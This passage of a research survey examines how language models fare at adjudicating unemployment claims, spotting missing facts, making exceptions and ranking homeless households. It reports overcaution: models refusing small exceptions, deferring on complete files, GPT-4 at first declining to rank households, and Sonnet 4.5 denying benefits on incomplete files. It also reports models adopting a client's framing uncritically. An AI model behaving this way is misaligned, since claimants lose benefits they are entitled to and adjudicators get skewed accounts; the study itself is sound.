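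A bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran discuss, supports this reading. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. The researchers estimated that an algorithm could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. But the New York judges had to predict a single event, and researchers can check such a prediction afterwards, unlike a judgement that a pay cut was unreasonable.

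The unfavourable reading comes from legal realism, which holds that judges respond to more than the written law. Some realists also think that they should, and that a judge who bends a rule to avoid an absurd result may help the law keep public support. Posner and Saran lean towards the unfavourable reading. They argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the experienced judges, because it decided like the law students and few people would prefer students to experienced judges.

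That argument is weaker than it looks, because the experiment tested only a small part of a judge's job. Students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's remorse when it is legally irrelevant, and worse at nearly everything else judges do. Caseworkers also have less authority than appeal judges to remake the law, so a departure from the law that people might admire in a judge could be disobedience in a caseworker.

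The realists have a better argument when the law uses a standard. Formalism means deciding without regard to whether the result seems right, but an adjudicator can't decide whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" without some view of what is fair to ask of a worker. A model that ignores the claimant's eviction notice follows Colorado's law. If it also calls every cut above its usual threshold unreasonable, whatever the employer's finances, it omits a judgement that the same law requires. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments can distinguish these two kinds of formalism.

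### Can a model report what legal words mean?

Some lawyers hope that models can help with open texture by showing how people use a word. Posner and Saran describe work by Arbel and Hoffman (2024), who asked several models about ambiguous contract terms. In a dispute over Duke Ellington's royalties, the models interpreted "other affiliates" as including companies that became affiliates after the signing, a possibility that Arbel and Hoffman thought the court had overlooked. Arbel and Hoffman also used embeddings, which represent phrases as lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the phrases are. By this measure, "flood" in an insurance contract was closer to heavy rainfall than to a burst pipe. Engel and McAdams (2024) tested GPT on Hart's ban on vehicles in the park and found that its classifications of objects as vehicles matched people's answers reasonably well.

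In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025), Waldon and colleagues object that models' training text isn't a fair sample of ordinary language. They also found that small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi reports similar sensitivity to wording and substantial disagreement between models. An answer that changes when a lawyer rephrases the question is poor evidence of what the public means by a word.

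The accident experiment offers newer evidence on Choi's points. The older models disagreed a great deal, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer in every version, and GPT-5 didn't change its answers when the researchers altered their instructions. This reduces the worry about unstable answers, but only for one case and two models that were given the relevant statutes and precedents. It doesn't answer Waldon and colleagues' objection about the training text, because two models trained on similar text could misrepresent how people speak in the same way.

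In benefits law, the value of such reports depends on the word. A model that knew how people use "wages" might help an adjudicator decide whether the term covers unrecorded tips, unless the statute defined it differently. The same knowledge would help much less with "unreasonable", because the worker who refuses $25 an hour and the employer who can't afford $35 probably agree on what the word means but disagree about who should bear the loss.

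## Can a language model tell when it lacks the facts to decide, and find them out?

The car accident case included every fact GPT-5 needed, but Colorado adjudicators rarely have all the facts they need. A system that handled their claims would have to notice when a fact is missing, ask for it in words a claimant can understand, and recognise when the answer doesn't settle the matter.

### Deciding without the facts

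Afane and colleagues tested whether models notice missing facts by asking them 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. In 56% of the questions, the researchers left out one to four facts that the answer depended on, so the right response was "inconclusive". One question was about a worker fired for using a controlled substance at work without a prescription. Standard models decided this case correctly when the question covered all five of the statute's requirements, but they still gave a decision when the researchers left one out.

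The test covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and adjudicator guidance. The table shows the share of correct answers, first with a simple prompt and then with detailed instructions, including one to defer when critical facts were missing.

| System | Complete cases, simple prompt | Incomplete cases, simple prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
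|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the simple prompt, the four systems deferred in only 15% of the incomplete cases on average. They did better when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in 7% of those that lacked one. A file missing one fact looks complete, and it is probably the kind a busy adjudicator would most want help with.

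The wrong decisions could also be mostly refusals. Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. In effect, it counted the missing information against the worker. Michigan's MiDAS similarly recorded fraud because a claimant hadn't answered a questionnaire, but Sonnet 4.5 would also have written a paragraph of legal reasons for the refusal.

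The models guessed partly because of the simple prompt, which called for a "clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph". A new adjudicator given that instruction by a manager might guess too. The results show only what these models did by default when asked for a decision, so the models may still have been able to recognize that facts were missing.

### Telling the model to hold back

The detailed instructions told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, to list what they needed, and to check every deadline and threshold. The models were also to assume that the worker was available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the question indicated otherwise. Without these assumptions, a cautious model could have found information missing from almost any file.

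GPT 5.2 went from deferring in 30% of incomplete cases to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it now deferred too often. For a worker whose file is already complete, an unnecessary question can mean weeks without money while the agency waits for a reply.

Afane and colleagues call this the determination–deferral tradeoff. It was steep for GPT 5.2, but Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete cases while gaining 50 on incomplete ones, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case. So caution doesn't always reduce accuracy, though Sonnet 4.5 still decided more than half of the cases it should have left open.

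More elaborate reasoning made GPT 5.2 less likely to defer when it should. When it was given the same detailed instructions and also used chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, it deferred correctly in 57% of incomplete cases, down from 90%. When several copies of the model debated each case, the figure was 49%. This may be because these methods are designed to reach an answer, and a model can fill a gap with a plausible assumption along the way. Adding an explicit search for gaps to the same methods raised accuracy on incomplete cases to between 84% and 96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74%.

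### A checklist before the decision

SPEC, the researchers' three-agent system, searches for gaps in a separate step before making any decision. It first retrieves the relevant passages of the statute, the guide and the case law. The first agent uses these to draw up a checklist that separates required elements, considerations that may not apply, and principles of case law. The matching agent then compares the checklist with the file. If an item is unaddressed, it judges whether the gap is critical, meaning that the law requires the fact or the outcome depends on it. The supervising agent can then reject a quoted passage as legally insufficient, or close a gap if the missing fact follows reasonably from the stated ones.

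The paper defines the gap as the set of requirements that the facts don't satisfy. The system may decide only when no critical requirements remain in the gap.

Several rules keep the agents from accepting too little evidence or demanding too much. They accept a stated fact unless another stated fact contradicts it, and they don't ask for proof. They treat anything unstated as unknown, which favours neither side. A requirement about severity needs details of how often something happened and how bad it was, and a comparison needs numbers.

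In the pay-cut case, the checklist would include an unreasonable reduction, with its four factors, and an objection by the worker. The matching agent could quote the fall from $35 to $25. Nobody disputes the employer's "budget constraints", so SPEC would accept that they existed. But the phrase doesn't show how severe they were, and the employer's finances would probably stay on the list. The supervising agent might infer from the quick resignation that the worker didn't accept the new rate, but the resignation is weak evidence that the worker told the employer so.

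It is still unknown whether everyone took the cut, whether others agreed to it and what the state's economy was like. Under SPEC's rules these gaps block a decision, because the law requires the adjudicator to consider these facts. The output should therefore be "inconclusive", with questions for the employer about the other workers and the accounts, and a question for the worker about what they said to their manager. Neither is the right person to ask about Colorado's economy, but an agent with access to public statistics could look that up, which would be quicker than sending a form.

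SPEC scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, the same model that had refused benefits in two-thirds of the incomplete cases when used without SPEC. This is good evidence that the model could recognise most of the gaps but the simple prompt had failed to make it check for them.

The division of labour also mattered. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70% when the researchers merged the supervising agent with the matching agent, and was 75% when one agent did all three jobs. SPEC normally writes new instructions for each question, and accuracy was 83% when the researchers replaced these with fixed ones. SPEC still leaned towards deciding when it ran on Gemini 3 and towards deferring when it ran on GPT 5.2, so an agency that switched models would have to test the whole system again.

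As Afane and colleagues expect, SPEC's advantage over the simple prompt would be larger in practice, because real adjudicators seek more facts in 87% of claims, while only 56% of the benchmark's cases have gaps. But its lead over GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would shrink from nine points to two. If 87% of files were incomplete, GPT 5.2 with those instructions would score (0.87 × 90%) + (0.13 × 68%), or about 87%, and SPEC would still score 89%. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every question would also score 87%. An agency should therefore measure accuracy on complete and incomplete files separately, and track how long claimants wait.

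### When the gap isn't a clean one

Because the researchers had deleted the facts themselves, they knew exactly what was missing and could check answers against it. They acknowledge that information in real files may be vague or contradictory, and that people can disagree about whether a fact matters.

Suppose the worker in the pay-cut case had written, "I wasn't happy and I let them know," which might be an objection to the new rate or just a complaint on the way out. Or suppose the employer had written that "most of the team" was affected, without saying by how much. A checklist that offers only "satisfied" and "unaddressed" handles such answers badly, although the supervising agent could ask for clarification. If the replies are just as vague, someone has to decide that further questions are pointless and apply the burden of proof. A benchmark can't test that judgement if a definite fact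 would fill every gap in its cases.

### Getting the facts from a person

SPEC lists the missing information, but somebody still has to obtain it. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) presents BeNYfits, an early test of agents that ask for the information themselves. A language model played members of invented New York households, and an agent had to find out which benefits, from a pool of 82, they qualified for. The agent asked one question at a time, and after each answer it had to state whether it knew enough to decide.

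The researchers scored the agents with F1, a measure out of 100 that is high only if an agent finds most of the benefits a household can get and wrongly names few others. GPT-4o, told to reason before each step, scored 35.7, slightly below the 36.3 for random guessing. The ordinary agents often declared themselves ready before they had the facts they needed. They also tended to ask only about the person in the conversation when the rules covered the whole household, and they sometimes kept repeating nearly the same question.

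The team's own agent, ProADA, avoids some of this by writing a short program for each benefit. A program for a childcare benefit might need the number of children, their ages and the family's income. ProADA first runs the program with no information about the household, so the program stops with an error at the first missing value. A language model then writes a question asking for that value, and ProADA stores the answer and runs the program again, repeating these steps until the program returns a decision. Because each program stops as soon as the result is certain, it can skip questions that no longer matter.

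ProADA stops when a fact is missing, which was the main virtue of the old expert systems, and it uses a language model to do the tedious work of coding the rules. It scored 55.6 while asking about as many questions as the GPT-4o agent. On a set of households chosen to cover many different reasons for qualifying or failing to qualify, it still got only 63% of decisions right, while one of the researchers, playing the agent, got 90% right on a sample of 39.

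ProADA also had no way to continue when someone gave an unexpected answer such as "I don't know". In the pay-cut case, most workers would give that answer if an agent asked about their employer's finances. ProADA's program would have no definition of "unreasonable", so it might ask the worker whether the term applied, and the worker would presumably say yes.

### What newer models do with an incomplete story

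Models newer than GPT-4o still jumped to conclusions in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test that uses Chinese civil disputes. The researchers first checked whether ordinary people leave out what matters. Sixteen students read summaries of court cases for two minutes each, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Students without legal training wrote nearly as much as the law students but included only 68% of the decisive details, compared with 87%. Someone describing their own case would remember more of it, but might be just as unsure which parts were important.

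In one of these messages, a farmer wrote that a neighbour's sheep had eaten his crops and he had taken one of her sheep in retaliation. The police mediated, and both signed a document. Days later, the neighbour took 500 bundles of his cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 told him that he could "absolutely sue her". It did not ask what he had signed, although the document might have given her the cornstalks.

When a case lacked facts needed to decide it, GPT-5.4 predicted the outcome outright 41% of the time and explicitly pointed out the missing information 7% of the time. In another 32% of these cases, it explained how the answer would depend on the missing facts, which is a reasonable way to write to someone who may not reply. In the rest, it gave generic advice that ignored the missing facts.

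Zhang and colleagues then gave newer models 432 pairs of consultations, one complete and one lacking decisive details, and told them to ask a question when they needed to. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete consultations but only 61% of the complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a few points of it on both. So by October 2026, strong models with a suitable prompt usually noticed when something was missing, but they also asked for more information in about four out of ten cases that were ready to decide.

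The models also had trouble finding the right question. When the researchers required them to ask a question and gave them two attempts, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a relevant, answerable one in 26% of the incomplete cases. The models did worst when the missing details concerned amounts of money. This is a concern for unemployment claims, where a dispute may depend on wages and hours.

The test also measured whether asking led to better predictions of what the court had decided. The score measures agreement with the court, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and confusing a successful claim with a dismissed one carries a larger penalty than other errors.

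| Model | No questions | After up to three rounds of questions | With the complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

By asking questions, Claude Opus 5 regained about 40% of the performance it had lost because of the missing facts, and the other two models regained between a quarter and a third. A further experiment used constructed conversations in which the questions either did or didn't bring out the decisive facts. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.56 after the useful questions and 0.39 after the useless ones, which is lower than its score with no questions. Irrelevant answers may have distracted it, or the longer conversation may have made the file seem more complete than it was. So a model that asks more questions isn't necessarily safer for an agency to use.

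These clients were simulated, and most were unusually helpful. In a check on 72 cases, the simulator gave a sufficient, correct answer to 94% of direct questions. The court cases were also hard to predict even with all the facts.

### Quiet, trusting and confused people

How people tell their story also affects how well models interview them. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients in 461 Chinese and American cases and then write a legal memo. The models were better at collecting what clients offered than at checking it. The best of them, GPT-5.5, picked up 84% of the facts but made only 58% of the inquiries that legal experts thought necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 made 36% of those inquiries.

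They did worse with withdrawn clients, who gave short answers, and with dependent ones, who left everything to the lawyer. They had much less trouble with clients who argued with the lawyer, presumably because people reveal a lot when they argue. In a benefits office, a claimant who is ashamed of having lost a job, or who assumes that the agency already knows what it needs, may get a worse interview than one who is angry and talkative.

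The models also tended to adopt the client's view of the case. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 gathered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, yet its memo resolved none of the issues the experts had listed. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first testing whether the client had any right to the bonus. This tendency matters more in an adjudicator, who hears from two parties, than in a lawyer, who is supposed to be on the client's side. A model that adopts the framing of whichever account it reads could accept "budget constraints" as the reason for a pay cut without checking whether they were the real reason.

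*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could find the right social services for simulated people in Indiana by talking to them and searching a database of 3,971 services. Accuracy fell most when a person contradicted themselves once, for example by saying that Thursday morning suited them and also that they couldn't do Thursday morning. The person would give the true answer if the agent asked them to clarify. GPT-5.4 found the right services in 81% of ordinary conversations but only 19% of those with a contradiction. Qwen3.7-Max fell from 85% to 42%.

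The result is discouraging because one follow-up question would have cleared up the contradiction. But Li and colleagues limited conversations to eight turns, and GPT-5.4 used 7.7 on average when people contradicted themselves, so it may sometimes have run out of turns.

### Drafting questions for real claims

An adjudicator who forgets a question may have to send another round of letters. Magesh and colleagues hoped their question-drafting system would prevent some of these extra rounds. One model suggested topics, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift, and another drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator chose or typed in.

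Both models were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model that the agency could run itself, since claimants' records had to stay on its own systems. To train the drafting model, the researchers had a larger model improve the wording of experienced adjudicators' old questions. For each set of questions, other models wrote an instruction that could have produced it, such as "Ask about the incident that occurred with the manager on Jan. 11". The researchers then trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples to turn a claim and an instruction into questions.

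The eight adjudicators in the trial used the system every other week. Each of the 200 past claims went to four adjudicators, two of whom had the system's help. The agency's reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires blind and chose the one they would rather send. The pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent and the model's unedited drafts.

The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the original questions in 54% of comparisons, preferred the originals in 31% and rated the rest equal. This result is promising but not firm, because there were only 90 comparisons and a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the reviewers had no real preference.

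Adjudicators did no better on average with the system than without it. Across 750 comparisons, reviewers liked the questionnaires written with and without the system about equally. The system saved adjudicators an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. With it, they asked slightly more questions when they followed up (4.3 instead of 3.8), but they followed up on the same share of claims. All eight adjudicators called the system useful, although only half thought it saved them time. Editing the model's drafts seems to have used up the time they saved on writing, especially on complicated claims. The editing was worthwhile, because reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own.

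The model beat the agency's past work but did not help the agency's staff, which seems odd. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which would also explain why the adjudicators did well without the model. The adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, benefited from having no backlog, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

The explanations have different consequences for an agency. If skill was the reason, the system should help new recruits. If the reason was the lack of a backlog, the system should help most in a recession, when claims pile up. But if people wrote better questions because someone was going to read them, the agency could get much of the benefit by reviewing more questionnaires, without a model.

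Magesh and colleagues' reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unassisted questions to the model's unedited ones, so their conclusion that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions goes a little too far. The claims in the trial were also old, so nobody sent the new questions to a worker or an employer, and we don't know whether they would have brought out more facts or changed a decision.

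The average may hide a benefit for some adjudicators. Two said the system often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with it, and the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted work. These were also the two whose unassisted questions had compared badly with their colleagues', a difference that disappeared when they used the system. If this held across an agency, a claimant's chance of getting a thorough set of questions would depend less on which adjudicator handled the claim. But the researchers formed this group from survey answers, and it contained only two people. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would be a much better test.

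## Do language models recognise hardship and rank need as caseworkers do?

A caseworker who asks good questions sometimes learns a fact that the people who wrote the rule never considered, and then has to decide whether to make an exception. Where help is scarce, the caseworker also has to decide whose hardship is worse. Both decisions require a sense of how much a person's circumstances should matter.

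### Correcting a law that misfires

Aristotle gave the classic account of exceptions in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but some matters vary too much for a general rule to be right every time. Equity corrects the law where a general rule gives the wrong result. The person applying the law should decide as the lawmaker would have if they had known the facts. Aristotle compared equity to the lead rulers used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. In the *Rhetoric*, he imagined a law against striking someone with a metal object. A man who hits somebody while wearing a ring has broken the law as written, but hardly in the sense its author intended.

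Equity gives an official a reason to depart from a law's wording when the drafters overlooked something, as the lawmaker overlooked rings. It doesn't give the official a general power to waive an income limit because a family has only just missed it, since anyone who sets a limit of $150 knows that some family will earn $151. Lawmakers can grant such a power expressly, as Colorado does for late appeals with good cause.

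### Flour for $10.01

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) compared how often people and models depart from a stated policy in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a request that broke the policy by one of six amounts. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. In another, a counsellor can hand out food stamps the same day only to families with a gross monthly income of $150 or less. Other families may wait up to 45 days, and the family in the office has an income between $151 and $400.

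In December 2024, 303 people in the US answered all ten scenarios, each at a randomly chosen level. Most were flexible about small breaches. 92% would buy the flour at $10.01, and 79% would give out the food stamps at $151. They became stricter as the breach grew. 60% would deliver a pizza a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery area, but only 9% would deliver one 15 miles outside it.

The researchers gave the same scenarios to 13 models, the strongest of which were Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models usually refused, whatever the size of the breach. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, than Claude models in 58, than Llama models in 55 and than Gemini models in 48. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still wouldn't spend the extra cent, because the friend might be upset. Reasoning step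 by step narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o mini and people by only 4 percentage points, from 45 to 41.

By Aristotle's test, the gap that DiSorbo and colleagues treat as a failure of the models is a failure in only some of the scenarios. In one, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, and the shop takes back shirts only in their original condition. The shop presumably meant to keep customers from returning shirts they had damaged themselves, so the 73% of people who accepted the return were correcting an oversight. The 79% who gave out food stamps at $151 were ignoring a limit that applied exactly as written. The models that refused were following the rules, as a real eligibility worker would have to. Posner and Saran found a similar indifference to sympathy in court cases, where the law gave sympathy no role.

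### Training a model to make exceptions

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, training them further on a small set of examples. Some versions learned from people's yes-or-no answers to one scenario, and others from both the answers and people's reasons. The table shows the average gap between each model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
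|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The paper concludes that the reasons were critical. They helped GPT-4o a great deal, although it was trained on only 50 per scenario, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came slightly closer to people's judgments when trained on answers without reasons. The GPT-4o results also cover a slightly different set of scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets.

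The bottom row matters most to an agency. A model that had learned from one scenario made decisions more like people's in the other nine, and a further check showed that it wasn't just answering yes more often. It had picked up some of people's sense of which breaches are serious. That is impressive, but a model that has learned from shoppers that a penny over the limit doesn't matter may apply the same lesson to food stamps, where a dollar over does matter. DiSorbo and colleagues recommend training on the decisions and reasons of an organisation's own staff, who may keep closer to policy than the public does. A benefits agency would need to include plenty of examples in which staff felt sorry for someone but correctly refused.

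### Newer models and the purpose of a rule

Other research suggests that models can take a rule's purpose into account. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict, such as someone in brand-new shoes entering a room with a no-shoes rule meant to keep the floor clean. Earlier experiments of this kind had found very high correlations between models' and people's judgements. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) builds on the exceptions experiment with a prompt that makes the model work out the user's goal, classify the rule and weigh the outcomes before it decides. It reports much better decisions without fine-tuning.

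By late 2026, models differed widely in how literally they read rules. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models judged Korean support dialogues against written rules. In 36 cases, the client's situation called for an exception, but the client mentioned it only indirectly. GPT-5.4 nano gave the literal verdict about 90% of the time, while two Gemini models did so about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 65% of the time when the rules were in English and 78% when they were in Korean. Claimants often mention hardship indirectly because they don't know which of their troubles matter legally. An agency's choice of model, or even the language of its rules, could therefore determine whether that hardship is taken into account.

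Models can also be too flexible. *JusticeAxis* (2026) measures how often models' legal judgments apply rules too rigidly and how often they use discretion without grounds. Claude Sonnet 5 was too rigid in 12% of cases and ungrounded in 4%, while GPT-5.6 showed either fault in only about 6%. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B was too rigid in 20% and ungrounded in 45%. If an agency chose a small model like this for privacy and then prompted it to be more understanding, the model might use discretion without grounds even more often.

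### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

A caseworker with one place in transitional housing and several families waiting has to compare their hardships. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues tested how models do this. They began with ten pairs of household profiles drawn from St. Louis records, which an earlier study had shown to 458 online participants. One household in each pair would get transitional housing and the other an emergency shelter. The profiles included details such as income, disability and the number of children. In some versions, the model also saw each household's predicted chance of needing homeless services again within two years.

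Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made each choice ten times. GPT-4 at first declined, saying it wasn't qualified. Given only the profiles, a model tended to repeat its choice for any one pair, but it might favour the higher-risk household in one pair and the lower-risk household in the next. The human participants had been similarly inconsistent. Given only the predictions, seven of the eight models favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose the higher-risk one. People had also divided into these two groups. The prompt didn't tell the models which goal to pursue, so neither choice was a mistake.

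The main experiment used confidential questionnaires from 1,584 households, collected between 2021 and 2024. The researchers couldn't send these to an outside company, so they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on their own machines. Models rank long lists badly, so the researchers had them compare two households at a time. They picked 40% of the possible pairs at random, or about 21,000 comparisons for the 325 single adults alone.

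A method called Rank Centrality turned these choices into a full ranking. It scores each household by the share of time an imaginary walker would spend there, if the walker always moved to a household that the model had chosen over the present one. The walker spends most time at households that the model chose often, especially over others that it also chose often. If the model chose A over B, B over C and A over C, the walker ends up at A. If it chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the walker keeps circling and the three households tie.

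The researchers ran the whole process twice with each model. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Model | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With agreement this low, a family's place in the queue would depend heavily on which run the agency used. The factors behind the rankings were unstable too. Living in a car moved a single adult in opposite directions in Llama's first and second rankings. Unanswered questions also affected where households ranked, so a parent who preferred not to discuss time in jail might have moved up or down as a result.

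Neither model's rankings agreed closely with the scores that St. Louis uses officially. Llama's rankings ran slightly against the VI-SPDAT, which adds up points from the questionnaire, in all three groups, and DeepSeek's agreed with it only slightly. The correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. Correlations with a second official score, which measures medical frailty, were also close to zero.

Pokharel and colleagues also checked how well each ranking predicted which households later received intensive housing help. Each figure below is the probability that a household that received this help was ranked above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

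| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Medical frailty score | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B (two runs) | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 7B (two runs) | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

The models and the official scores both predicted poorly. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT predicted clearly better than DeepSeek, but its lead over Llama was small enough to be chance. For families, no model or official score did much better than random guessing. This is partly because a household's chances depend on whether a suitable place is free when it asks, which no questionnaire records.

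The paper concludes that the results "seriously question" replacing caseworkers with AI. The results are good evidence against letting these two models rank households with this prompt, but much weaker evidence about larger models, which the researchers tested only on the ten pairs. The prompt also partly caused the poor agreement with the official scores, because it asked which household to prioritise without mentioning that St. Louis puts the most vulnerable first.

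### What a clearer question changed

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) reused the same questionnaires with a new prompt. The prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after getting help. It also required a short justification, which the researchers found made the choices more consistent.

The two runs now agreed closely for all three small models tested. In the worst case, the two rankings put about 93 of every 100 pairs of households in the same order. Both studies tested Llama 3 8B, so the earlier instability wasn't a fixed property of the model. The researchers changed several things at once, including how they extracted the answers, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

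Some contradictions remained, in which a model put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Random choices would produce such a circle in 25% of all groups of three households. The figures in the paper imply that the models produced one in between 2% and 5%. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most stable rankings of families but also the most circles. Before trusting a model with hundreds of households, an agency could check for circles by having it compare every pair among 30, which takes only 435 comparisons.

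A ranking can be stable without reflecting need, as alphabetical order would be. The follow-up didn't compare its rankings with official scores or caseworkers' decisions, so it removes one objection to the models but doesn't show that they can recognise need. A more elaborate system might not solve the problem either. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (2025), models with deep-research or agent features distributed childhood lead tests between neighbourhoods and several times sent them to areas with lower measured risk.

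### Following a family through its case notes

A questionnaire describes a household on one day, but caseworkers often know a family for months. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could follow a case over that longer period. They worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. Its records covered 720 families and included 52,748 case notes and service plans that set out what each family should work on. A plan might say that a father should learn to control his anger.

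The researchers took 100 cases of varying length, containing 6,031 notes in total. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one note and one planned activity at a time, and prompted it to summarise the note and identify whether it showed progress on the activity or work towards it. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about the doubtful ones.

The model agreed with the human labels on 80% of notes in the shortest cases and 73% in the longest. It mostly erred by marking irrelevant notes as relevant. It did this with 47% of the irrelevant notes in cases that lasted roughly eight months to a year, compared with 27% in the shortest cases. If a plan mentioned a "support system", the model tended to count any kind of support. The researchers had removed names for privacy, which made it easy to credit one parent with what the other had done. The model also missed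 relevant notes, for instance when a hospital's initials were the only sign that a mother was getting psychiatric care.

Long cases were harder partly because families' problems changed. A plan might call for a parent to spend more time talking with a child, and then a court would put the parent under house arrest at another address. The caseworker dealt with the new crisis, and the plan stayed out of date until the next review.

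Some notes puzzled the people too. One plan required the agency to connect two separated parents with a mediator. The parents kept fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. It was unclear whether this counted as progress on the plan. A manager might say no, because mediation wasn't the caseworker's job, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. In another case, a parent cancelled visits with a child. The first few cancellations looked harmless, and only after several more did the agency staff agree that they were a sign of trouble.

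Moon and colleagues conclude that models can't replicate the way caseworkers reach decisions, by talking with colleagues and supervisors and revising their view as events unfold. But their experiment gave the model little opportunity to do so. The model was given one note at a time, so it couldn't have detected a run of cancelled visits. An average family's notes come to about 18,000 words, which a current model can process at once. A larger model with the whole file might well detect the pattern. The study didn't test whether it would also raise the right doubts about the mediation, or revise its answer when a colleague objected.

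The study also doesn't report how often two experienced caseworkers would agree if they labelled the notes separately. Without that figure, it is hard to know how bad 73% is.

### Which answers should count as right?

The verdict on the models changes with the standard of comparison.

| Compared with | How the models did | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Similar to people on the ten housing pairs, much stricter on exceptions | Ordinary people aren't bound by benefits law |
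| Past caseworker decisions | Poor, but often no worse than the official scores | Decisions also depend on vacancies and workload |
| Official scores | Almost no agreement in the 2025 rankings | The scores have weaknesses of their own |
| What later happened to the household | Not tested for the St. Louis rankings | Nobody sees what the other service would have done |
| Agreement among experts after discussion | Partly tested on the case notes, worse in longer cases | Slow and expensive, and experts can share a prejudice |

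Past decisions are the easiest standard because agencies already have them. They also contain knowledge about need, since it seems to have helped when St. Louis caseworkers departed from the usual pattern. But the decisions also depended on whether places were free in the week a family asked, and a model that predicted them perfectly would have learned that too.

Official scores carry the authority of a public process, so they are a fair test of whether a model follows local policy if it has been told what the policy is, but a poor test of whether it understands need. Researchers have criticised the VI-SPDAT for racial bias and weak predictions, and it has fallen out of favour. Any official ranking also reflects choices about whom to help. In an example from *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026), a priority system gives refugees a 26% higher chance of housing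 than other applicants, while spreading the places across groups reduces the gap to 13%. A model can't tell from the applicants' files which approach is fairer.

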